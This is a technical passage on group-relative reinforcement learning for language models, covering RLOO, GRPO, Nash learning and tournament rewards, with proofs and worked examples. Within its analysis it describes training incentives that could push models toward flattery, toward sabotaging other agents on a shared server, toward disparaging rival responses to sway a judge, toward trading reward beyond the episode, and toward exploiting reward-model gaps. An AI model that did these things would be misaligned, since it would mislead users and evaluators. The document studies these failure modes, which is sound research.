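The methods described so far differ in how far forward in time a reward reaches. Training can also link responses to one another. For each prompt, the trainer independently samples a group of responses and scores each one relative to the rest, so every update contains rewards that other responses earned. This does not turn the group into one large episode, provided that no response can affect another's reward, as a few lines of algebra show.

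### Three versions of the advantage

PPO gets its baseline, the reference value subtracted from each reward, from a second network, which is often about as large as the policy. A group of responses supplies a baseline without any extra network. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), named after the basic policy gradient algorithm, the baseline for a response is the average reward of the others in its group. Kool and colleagues proposed the method in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to preference fine-tuning. With $G$ responses and rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$:

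$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i$$

A simpler baseline is the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, which includes the response's own reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, subtracts this mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ:

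$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(R_j-\bar R)^2}$$

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", drops the division. Most research on these methods concerns math and programming, where an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the formulas work equally well with reward model scores.

Suppose a group has four responses and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

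| Method | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

All three make the correct response more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Lambert adds that, in practice, GRPO-style training also differs from RLOO because it applies the penalty for diverging from the reference policy as a separate term in the loss and uses PPO's limit on how far an update can move the policy.

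### Why the other rewards cancel out

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. A change in the parameters can therefore raise some of them only by lowering others, and the changes sum to zero. It follows that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero when the responses come from the policy itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

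Now let $f$ be any function of the other responses in the group, such as their average reward, and write $y_{-i}$ for those responses. If we hold them fixed, $f$ is a constant. Because the trainer sampled $y_i$ independently, its distribution stays the same whatever the others are, so the constant comes out of the inner average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y_{-i})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(y_{-i})\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\,\big|\,y_{-i}\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(y_{-i})\cdot 0\big] = 0$$

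The RLOO baseline $b_i$ is such a function, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i-b_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]$$

The baseline does change the noise in the updates. In the earlier examples, a model chooses between two answers with equal probability, with gradients of +0.5 and −0.5. If the first answer earns 10 and the second 11, an update without a baseline is either +5 or −5.5, and the average is −0.25, toward the second answer. If we instead sample two responses and score each by its reward minus the other's, the update is 0 when both give the same answer and −0.5 for either response when they differ. The average is still −0.25, but no update is larger than 0.5 in magnitude.

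The update for a whole group contains products of one response's reward and another response's gradient. The same argument shows that each of these products averages to zero, so on average a response gets neither credit nor blame for how the others did. By Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode is still one response, or one conversation if the group consists of conversations.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, state that a per-token baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if, given the text so far, its information is independent of the next token. The baseline may therefore use a reference answer that the policy never sees, or the other responses and their rewards. It may not use later tokens of the same response, that response's reward, or any feedback the response later produces. They tested a baseline that uses permitted information on a program-reasoning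 task with groups of four responses. A value network given the other three responses and their rewards led to better training than either the group mean or an ordinary value network. Because the network supplied only a baseline, it could help only by reducing noise in the updates.

The proof also assumes that the policy that wrote the responses is the one the trainer updates. In large systems, separate programs generate responses and update parameters, and their probabilities differ slightly. Trainers correct for this by multiplying each gradient by a ratio of the two probabilities, usually clipped to prevent extreme values. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that after clipping, the weighted gradients no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. Subtracting the group mean fixes this if the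 whole response has one ratio, but a bias generally remains if each token has its own. That bias depends on how a response's own reward relates to its own tokens, and it does not credit any response for another's reward.

### Counting the response's own reward

The group mean contains $R_i$ itself, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But the mean is a weighted average of $R_i$ and the leave-one-out baseline:

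$$\bar R = \frac{R_i+(G-1)\,b_i}{G} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_i-\bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

Each advantage is the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant, so the expected update is the expected RLOO update multiplied by the same constant. The constant is 0.5 for a group of two, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. In the table above, the advantages 0.75 and −0.25 are three quarters of the RLOO advantages, 1 and −0.33.

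Han and Hu conclude that Dr. GRPO and RLOO are equivalent in practice because the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, can compensate for the constant factor between them. Bay and Yearick (2026) agree in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. However, the constant can change the relative strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If the penalty is part of the reward, the constant shrinks both equally. If it is a separate term in the loss, the constant shrinks only the reward, so with groups of four, a penalty of strength $\beta$ acts like one of $\frac{4}{3}\beta$. The model then stays somewhat closer to the reference policy, but the ranking of responses doesn't change.

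### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division in GRPO is a different matter. The standard deviation depends on the response's own reward and multiplies the advantage instead of shifting it, so the cancellation no longer holds. This is the advantage of a correct response when one, two or three of the four are correct:

| Correct responses | RLOO | Group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
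| 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

In every column, a correct response gets less credit when more of the others are correct too. With RLOO and the group mean, this has no effect on average because the advantage of a wrong response falls by the same amount. With the group mean, the gap between a correct and a wrong response is always 1. With GRPO, the gap changes from 2.31 to 2 and back to 2.31 as the number of correct responses rises, so the division gives some groups more weight than others.

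Bay and Yearick work out the weight exactly for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, let $\bar g_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $\bar g_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The update for the prompt, averaged over the group, is:

$$\text{group mean: } \sigma^2(\bar g_+-\bar g_-), \qquad \text{GRPO: } \sigma(\bar g_+-\bar g_-), \qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

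The updates with and without division by the group's standard deviation both move the policy from wrong answers toward correct ones, but they weight prompts differently. Division narrows the lead of prompts where the model is still undecided over those it has nearly mastered, without reversing it. With eight responses, an even split has weight 0.25 without division and 0.5 with it, while a seven-to-one split has weight 0.11 and 0.33. The lead therefore falls from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that division inflates the advantages in a seven-to-one group, so that nearly mastered prompts outweigh undecided ones. The odd response does get an advantage 2.65 in size, compared with 1 for each response in an even split, but the other seven get only 0.38 each, and the update as a whole has less weight than that of an even split.

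Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards shifts training considerably toward extremely easy and extremely hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculated that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, the division raises these problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In the limit of large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$. Improving from 5% to 10% on one problem then counts almost twice as much as improving from 50% to 55% on another.

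With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which response training favors. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in a group of two, the normalized advantage is +1 for the response with the higher reward and −1 for the other, however large the difference. Training then in effect rewards how often a response wins, not its average score. Suppose a plain answer always scores 6, while a joke scores 10 with 40% of raters and 5 with the rest. The joke averages 7, so RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, favors it. In groups of two with the division, training favors the plain answer because it beats the joke 60% of the time.

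Scoring a response against its group doesn't extend the episode. The division changes how much a response's own result counts, but a response still can't improve its position by changing the others' results.

### Groups with identical rewards

If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group causes no update. GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero, which Vojnovic and Yun treat as zero. With a success rate of $p$, rewards of 0 and 1, and groups of $G$ responses, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is 32% for a success rate of 25% and groups of four. Bay and Yearick report 44% on Big-Math with groups of eight.

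Many trainers set aside groups whose responses all have the same reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra groups and discards the uniform ones. The trainer in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores only responses with nonzero advantages and waits until it has enough for a full batch.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examined the groups that remain. They compare the estimated advantage $\hat A = r-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the success rate in the group, with the advantage $A = r-p$ that we would get if we knew the policy's actual success rate on the prompt. The error is $p-\hat p$, which averages to zero over all groups. But among the set $\mathcal S$ of groups with at least one correct and one wrong response, the average is:

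$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A-A\mid \mathcal S\big]=\frac{p(1-p)\big[p^{G-1}-(1-p)^{G-1}\big]}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}$$

The average error in the estimated advantages is negative for success rates below one half, zero at one half and positive above it. On a hard prompt, every response failed in most of the discarded groups, so the remaining groups have a higher average success rate than the policy. With $p=0.25$ and $G=4$, the average success rate in the mixed groups is 36%, and the estimated advantages are 0.11 too low on average.

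Yang and colleagues also calculated how often the estimate is too low for groups of up to eight, assuming that success rates are spread evenly. It is too low more than 63% of the time for prompts with a success rate below 50%, and more than 78% of the time below 25%. Below 12.5% it is always too low, because a mixed group of eight has at least one correct response and so a mean of at least 12.5%.

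The theorem is consistent with the proof that the other rewards cancel out, because the two results concern different averages. The proof averages the update over all groups, while the theorem averages the advantage over mixed groups only. Uniform groups contribute zero, so discarding them doesn't change the sum of the updates. The average update from a mixed group is the average over all groups divided by the probability that a group is mixed, which is 0.68 in the example, so its direction is the same. Yang and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't mean the baseline is biased over all groups.

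Discarding groups doesn't change the relative weights of prompts if the trainer draws new prompts until the batch is full. This prompt's updates are larger by a factor of 1/0.68, but it gets into the batch only 68% of the time, so the two effects cancel out. The relative weights would change only if the trainer kept sampling the same prompt until its group was mixed, which would give extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

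A second claim in the paper is that a correct answer to a hard prompt gets too little credit. In the example, its average advantage in mixed groups is 0.57, compared with $1-p = 0.75$. But nearly all of this shortfall comes from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, since three quarters of 0.75 is 0.56. With RLOO, the average in the same groups would be 0.76, slightly too high. Selecting only mixed groups mainly distorts the penalty for a wrong answer, which averages −0.43 with RLOO, compared with $-p = -0.25$.

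Their remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), uses earlier batches to keep a running estimate $C$ of the model's overall success rate, and compares each group's success rate $\hat p$ with it. If $\hat p$ is below $C$, it multiplies the advantages of correct responses by $e^{|\hat p-C|}$ and those of wrong responses by $e^{-|\hat p-C|}$. If $\hat p$ is above $C$, it swaps the two factors. A constant then scales all advantages. For example, if $C$ is 0.5 and one of four responses is correct, the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 become 0.96 and −0.19 before this scaling.

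Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 46.5% with GRPO to 48.7% with the correction for Qwen3-4B, and from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B. The evidence that the gain comes from removing a bias is weaker. Doubling the group size to 16 should shrink the bias sharply, but it raised the smaller model's average only to 47.0%. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed 0.5 gave 47.8%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on it. The simplest explanation is that putting more weight on correct answers to hard problems helps, whether or not the original weights were wrong.

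Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias directly. They took 50 prompts from each of two datasets, choosing prompts on which exactly one of eight responses was correct, and sampled 128 responses to each. The model's success rate was below one in eight for 24 of the 50 prompts in one dataset and 15 of the 50 in the other, so the group mean had not overstated the success rate on most of these prompts.

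With cross-batch weighting, earlier responses affect later updates. A batch with many correct answers raises $C$, which makes later groups look harder by comparison and changes their weights. But those weights multiply only the gradients of the later responses. The earlier responses get no credit for changing $C$, so the episode stays the same length. Similarly, in Carlsmith's thought experiment, the plain policy gradient gives an agent no credit for making the next day rich.

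### What the whole group has in common

Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for flattery, and all four responses in a group flatter the user. The group mean also rises by 3, so the bonus doesn't change any response's advantage. Training neither reinforces nor discourages flattery until a group contains a response without it.

The group baseline doesn't remove the average pressure toward flattery. If the model flatters 99% of the time, about 4% of groups of four include a response that doesn't, and that response gets a large negative advantage. Without a baseline, nearly every response would give a tiny push toward flattery, and the rare response without it would cause no change if flattery were the only source of reward. The expected update is the same in both cases, but the group baseline concentrates it in a few groups.

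The same holds for penalties, which affects Carlsmith's proposal to penalize a model for giving up gold coins now to get more after the episode. If all four responses accept the trade, they all get the same penalty, and the update is zero. The method works only if the model sometimes refuses. A trainer who saw the penalties in the logs might wrongly assume they were having an effect.

The four responses may also share only a part, such as an opening sentence. The tokens in that sentence have the same gradients in each response, so their total update is proportional to the sum of the advantages, which is zero. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that these updates don't cancel when responses have different weights. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. If the correct response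 has 100 tokens and the three wrong ones have 200 each, the weighted sum is $0.75/100 - 3\times0.25/200 = 0.00375$, and training strengthens the opening. If the correct response has 400 tokens instead, the weighted sum is −0.0019, and training weakens the same opening. Dr. GRPO also removes this weighting by length, so the updates cancel again.

Relative scoring can also reinforce a wrong answer when the whole group does badly. If a judge gives four wrong answers −2, −2, −2 and −1, the last one has an advantage of 0.75, and training makes it more likely. To correct this, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, replace the group mean with a minimum acceptable score whenever the mean is lower. With a minimum of 0, all four advantages become negative. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to rate solutions to math or programming problems, and the change improved performance in the domain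 the model had not trained on.

If the aim is to maximize average reward, though, the positive advantage is not a mistake, since a −1 is better than a −2. The proof also implies that applying Garg and colleagues' minimum to the leave-one-out baseline would not change the expected update, because the baseline would still depend only on the other rewards. Their version changes the expected update only because the group mean includes the response's own reward. Much of the benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds from step to step. Garg and colleagues argue that too much credit for mediocre answers makes a model settle too early on a few solutions.

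### Groups at single steps of a longer task

For an agent that takes many steps, a group can consist of complete attempts at the same task, but all the steps in an attempt then share one advantage. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced a method, GiGPO, that also compares individual steps. Attempts at one task often pass through the same situation, such as the same page of search results in an online shop. GiGPO finds these repeated states after the attempts have finished and groups all the actions that the agent took from each of them. It then compares their discounted returns from that step onward. As *State2State* (2026) writes the result, the advantage of action $a_t$ in attempt $\tau_i$ is:

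$$A(a_t^{(i)}) = A^E(\tau_i)+\omega\,A^S(a_t^{(i)})$$

$A^E$ compares whole attempts, $A^S$ compares actions from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of $A^S$. Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). It beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop, with almost no additional computing time.

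Their example shows how step groups can break the independence condition. In one attempt, the agent clicks on the wrong item, goes back to the search results and clicks on the right one. In a second attempt, it moves to the next page and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the returns are 0.90 for clicking on the wrong item, 1 for clicking on the right item and 0 for moving to the next page. Subtracting the mean, 0.63, gives advantages of 0.27, 0.37 and −0.63 before any division.

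The first two actions come from the same attempt, so the baseline for the wrong click includes a success that followed from it. Venkatraman and colleagues rule out this kind of later feedback. If the group contained only these two actions, the mean would be 0.95 and the wrong click would get −0.05, although it was part of a successful attempt. That seems to be what a trainer would want, since the click wasted two steps, but the ordinary policy gradient wouldn't produce it. The distortion stays within one attempt, where it changes how credit is divided among the steps, and the episode still ends with the task.

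*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem. Every step in a failed attempt has a return of 0, so a useful action gets the same credit as a useless one from the same state. In one household task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and opening the cabinet in one failed attempt got the same credit as an action that achieved nothing in another. PGPO estimates the value of each state as the average return from it across all attempts in the group, and credits an action with the next state's value minus the current one's. If attempts succeed 30% of the time from the closed cabinet and 50% from the open one, opening it earns 0.2 even in an attempt that fails.

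Here the action determines which other attempts count, so their results are not only a baseline but also a forecast of where the action leads, much like the Q-values in the section on whole conversations. The agent can't change how the other attempts turned out, so it can gain from them only by reaching better states.

### When one response can affect another

Every argument so far depends on that last condition. It holds when a model writes several answers to the same prompt, each without seeing the others, and a reward model scores them one at a time. It can fail when agents share an environment. Suppose two coding agents from the same group run their programs on one server. Either agent can flood the server with requests, which slows its own work a little and the other agent's a lot.

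| Behavior | Own success rate | Other agent's success rate | Credit without baseline | Credit after subtracting the other's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the server alone | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flood the server | 40% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Without a baseline, training favors the agent that leaves the server alone, because flooding lowers its own success rate. With RLOO, training favors flooding, because the other agent's reward now depends on the first agent's action, and subtracting that reward as a baseline rewards the first agent for lowering it. Using the group mean as the baseline halves the credits but still favors flooding. In a group of four, an agent that could harm only one of the three others would still gain slightly from flooding, with a credit of 0.03 compared with 0 for leaving the server alone.

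In the thought experiment about agents on successive days, an agent can take +1 for itself or give +10 to the next day's agent. If the trainers put two successive days into one group and used RLOO, the first day's agent would lose 1 point by cooperating, and its baseline would rise by 10. The gradient would then push against cooperation with a difference of 11 points, compared with 1 point under the plain policy gradient. By Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode of the first day's action would now include the next day's reward, because that reward affects the action's gradient. Training would penalize the agent for making the next day better, whereas a reward for the two agents' joint result would favor helping.

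Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by running each attempt in its own copy of the environment, with the same starting state. Separate copies are not enough if the attempts share something else, such as a limited number of calls to an outside service or a memory that later attempts can read. The judge can also link the responses if one model reads all four together before scoring them. A sentence in one response that casts doubt on the others can then lower their scores, which lowers the group baseline and gives more credit to the response that contains the sentence.

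## Rewards that come from comparing two responses

When a judge reads several responses together, one response can change the scores of the others. Some training methods create this dependence deliberately by rewarding a response for beating another. Most preference fine-tuning also starts from comparisons but uses them differently.

In the more common approach, raters compare pairs of responses, trainers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, and the reward model then scores each new response alone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a current version, in which GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score. In the other approach, the reward is the result of comparing a response with another that the current policy wrote to the same prompt, so neither response has a score of its own.

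### Scores fitted to comparisons

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so raters' choices don't determine the scores themselves. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, state that for choices without prompts, reward functions that imply the same choice probabilities differ only by a constant. Raters never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. In ordinary single-response training, this constant doesn't change the average update. Suppose the model gives either of two answers with equal probability, so the gradients of the log-probability are +0.5 and −0.5. With scores of 3 and 1, the updates are +1.5 and −0.5. With scores of 103 and 101, they are +51.5 and −50.5. The average is +0.5 in both cases, and subtracting a baseline removes the extra noise.

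Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't matter when the model's behavior has no effect on which prompt it gets. In a conversation, though, the model's earlier answers are part of the next prompt. Suppose a reward model scores each response separately and the trainers add up the scores. If the constant happens to be 3 points higher after a direct answer than after a clarifying question, the sum gives the direct answer 3 extra points that don't reflect anyone's preference. Comparing whole conversations with the same opening can rule out such a gap, but comparing single responses can't, because raters only compare responses to the same history.

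A fitted score can also depend on what else the raters saw. Suppose 70% of raters prefer informative answers and 30% prefer concise ones. If each rater chooses among one concise answer and three nearly identical informative ones, the concise answer gets 30% of the choices and each informative one gets about 23%. The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to four options gives the concise answer the highest score. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this reversal with concise answers from GPT-3.5 and informative ones from GPT-4. Their example needs more than two options, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that scores fitted to pairs can also depend on which policy wrote the responses. In both cases, the other responses affect the reward model before the policy trains on it, and a new response can't change them.

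Raters need not compare whole episodes. The standard form of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of longer episodes and the agent then trained on the learned rewards. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, lists this method among those that compare segments of an agent's behavior and assign credit to single steps through a learned reward. If a clip covers 25 steps of an episode of 1,000, a step can get credit for a reward 900 steps later, although no rater saw both moments in one clip. How far ahead a step can get credit depends on how the trainers add up the learned rewards, not on the length of the clips.

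### A policy that no other policy beats

A single score for each response implies a ranking, and people's preferences may not form one. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers, here called brief, detailed and example-based. Suppose 30% of raters always prefer the detailed answer to the brief one, 35% always prefer the brief answer to the example-based one, and 35% always prefer the example-based answer to the detailed one. Each group chooses at random between the answers in the other two pairs. The detailed answer then beats the brief one 65% of the time, the brief one beats the example-based one 67.5% of the time, and the example-based one beats the detailed one 67.5% of the time.

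A Bradley–Terry reward model scores the brief answer slightly higher than the others because its average win rate is 51%. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, training would produce a model that always gives the brief answer, even though raters prefer the detailed one 65% of the time. If the first group of raters grew from 30% to 36% and the other groups shrank to 32% each, the model would always give the detailed answer instead.

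*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work that drops the assumption of a ranking and looks for a policy whose outputs people prefer to those of any other policy. In Nash learning, Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$, the aim is:

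$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The policy $\pi^*$ does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Since any policy ties with itself, $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy. The name comes from game theory, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the example, $\pi^*$ gives the brief and detailed answers 35% of the time each and the example-based answer 30% of the time. Each of the three answers then beats this mixture exactly half the time.

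Nash learning and score maximization can favor different answers even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, a brilliant answer has a score of 2.20, a decent one 0.69 and a poor one 0, and the model can write brilliant answers only if it writes twice as many poor ones. This mix averages 0.73, so score maximization favors it over always writing the decent answer. But the decent answer beats an answer drawn from this mix 50.5% of the time, so Nash learning favors the decent answer.

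For each prompt, Nash learning samples one response $y$ from the current policy and another, $y'$, from an opponent. The update is:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Only the first response's gradient appears. The baseline of one half is the probability that a response beats an identical one, and the last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the blend can range from pure self-play to a fixed opponent.

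Munos and colleagues tested this range on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the final judge. A policy that trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but won only 15% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF model. This may be because almost any decent summary beats the starting model, so winning gives little information about which summary is better. Pure self-play won 49% of comparisons with the RLHF model, and a blend with a small share of the reference policy won 60%. Munos and colleagues caution that these tests illustrate the method but don't establish that it is better, because they did not tune the methods heavily and the RLHF model learned from a different model of preferences.

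### Why a policy can't improve its win rate against itself

In self-play, both responses come from the same policy. To find that policy's average win rate, let $y$ and $y'$ be two independent samples and suppose that $P(y' \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ y')$. Swapping the names of the two samples can't change the average, so:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y\succ y')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y'\succ y)\big] = 1 - P(\pi\succ\pi) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\pi\succ\pi) = \tfrac12$$

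A terrible policy and an excellent one both beat themselves exactly half the time. No change to the parameters can alter this number, so its gradient is zero. Written out, the gradient has one part for each response:

$$\nabla_\theta P(\pi_\theta\succ\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y\succ y')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[P(y\succ y')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y')\big] = 0$$

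The first part credits $y$ with its own win rate. The second credits $y'$ with its opponent's win rate, so it cancels the first. The policy can learn if we drop the second part and treat the opponent as part of the environment, like the prompt. Yu proves that the first part is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. After each update, the trainers replace the frozen copy with the new policy.

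Suppose the model writes two types of answer, and type A beats type B 70% of the time. Two answers of the same type each win half the time. If the model writes both types equally often, a type A answer is compared with another A half the time and with a B half the time, so its average reward is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.6$. The average reward for a type B answer is 0.4. The table repeats this calculation as A becomes more common. The last column shows the average update for one response when a single parameter sets the log-odds of writing A.

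| Share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward | Average update toward A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.050 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.50 | +0.018 |
| 99% | 0.502 | 0.302 | 0.50 | +0.002 |

The average reward stays constant, but A always gets 0.2 more than B, so the policy keeps moving toward A. As A becomes more common, both rewards fall because each response is compared with A more often. The updates shrink as B becomes rare.

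Now suppose the trainers reward each response with the sum of the pair's results. When A is compared with B, the sum is $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$, and when two answers of the same type are compared, it is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Every response earns 1 whatever it says, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, extend this result to groups in which each response's reward is its win rate against the others. A response's reward can raise its own probability, and so can its effect on the other responses' rewards, which enters the update with a weight $\alpha$. Win rates in a group of $G$ always add up to $G/2$, so whatever one response gains, the others lose. With $W(y)$ for the win rate of $y$ against the policy, the expected update is proportional to:

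$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\,W(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Crediting each response with the group's total gives $\alpha = 1$, and the update vanishes. Crediting each response with only its own win rate gives $\alpha = 0$. RLOO, or GRPO without division by the standard deviation, gives $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$, because subtracting the baseline credits a response for the others' losses. The baseline then depends on the response itself, which breaks the independence condition in the earlier proof that baselines cancel. This is harmless here because the others' losses to the response are its own wins counted a second time.

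The extra counting does matter if the reward has another part, such as a penalty for long answers. Suppose trainers use groups of two with the group mean as the baseline. The mean win rate is always one half, so subtracting it doesn't shrink the difference between a strong and a weak answer. But the baseline also includes half of each response's own length penalty, so the penalty counts only half as much as the trainers intended. In groups of eight, it would lose one eighth of its strength.

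By Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode in self-play is still one response. The opponent's text affects the update, but the response doesn't affect that text, because the policy generates the two independently. The comparison follows immediately and ends the episode. A winning response makes similar responses more common and future opponents stronger, but the update doesn't reward or penalize it for these later effects. Counting the policy's average win rate in later rounds would give the update nothing to optimize, since that average is always one half.

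A response can include a remark that lowers the judge's opinion of its opponent. Winning this way earns the same reward as winning by being better, so training can reinforce answers that disparage alternatives the user will never see.

### Win rates within a group

With more than two responses, a natural reward is the share of the others that a response beats. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used it to train an image generator. For a group of $G$ images, the reward for image $i$ is:

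$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i\succ y_j\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ and 0 otherwise. If a judge ranks four images consistently, the images' rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages as usual.

Wang and colleagues object to absolute scores because reward models often give similar images nearly the same score, and GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. In their experiments, the model learned to exploit these small gaps. Scores rose throughout training while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, depending on the reward model.

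Win rates don't remove this amplification, however. Dividing the four win rates above by their standard deviation gives the same four advantages. A judge that must choose between nearly identical images will still pick a winner, and training will treat that image as clearly better. Win rates therefore help mainly if the judge orders responses more accurately when it compares them side by side.

There is some evidence that language-model judges are more accurate when they compare responses than when they score each one separately. In Yu's tests, the difference was 7 to 10 percentage points, and it was larger for the stronger judge. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a judge that compares each reply with a fixed reference answer. When replies were scored separately instead, each group's scores fell within about a quarter of the available range. Scores computed from the judge's confidence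 in its preference had the opposite problem, giving near-maximal rewards for trivial differences. Plain verdicts worked best. Because Beam compares the policy's replies with a fixed reference rather than with each other, the policy's average win rate can rise as it improves.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight attempts takes 28 comparisons. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to 14. Its agents plan trips and write research reports, and each group includes one attempt for which the model always chose the most probable next token. The judge first compares the other seven with this attempt, which gives a rough order. A knockout tournament follows, with the highest seed against the lowest, so the best attempts don't eliminate each other early. The final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last. On the paper's travel benchmark, the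 tournament method reached a win rate of 32.5% against reference answers, almost the same as the 32.9% for comparing every pair.

In Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge sees two or four research reports at a time and picks the better half. Winners get a point and move to the next round. The trainers shuffle the reports and repeat the tournament up to eight times, then rescale the points to run from 0 to 1.

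Each method did better than training with absolute scores. The table shows the final test results, where a higher number is better and the measures differ from row to row:

| Method | Task | Best result with absolute scores | Result with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-GRPO | Images that match a description | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| ArenaRL | Travel planning | 17.2 | 41.8 |
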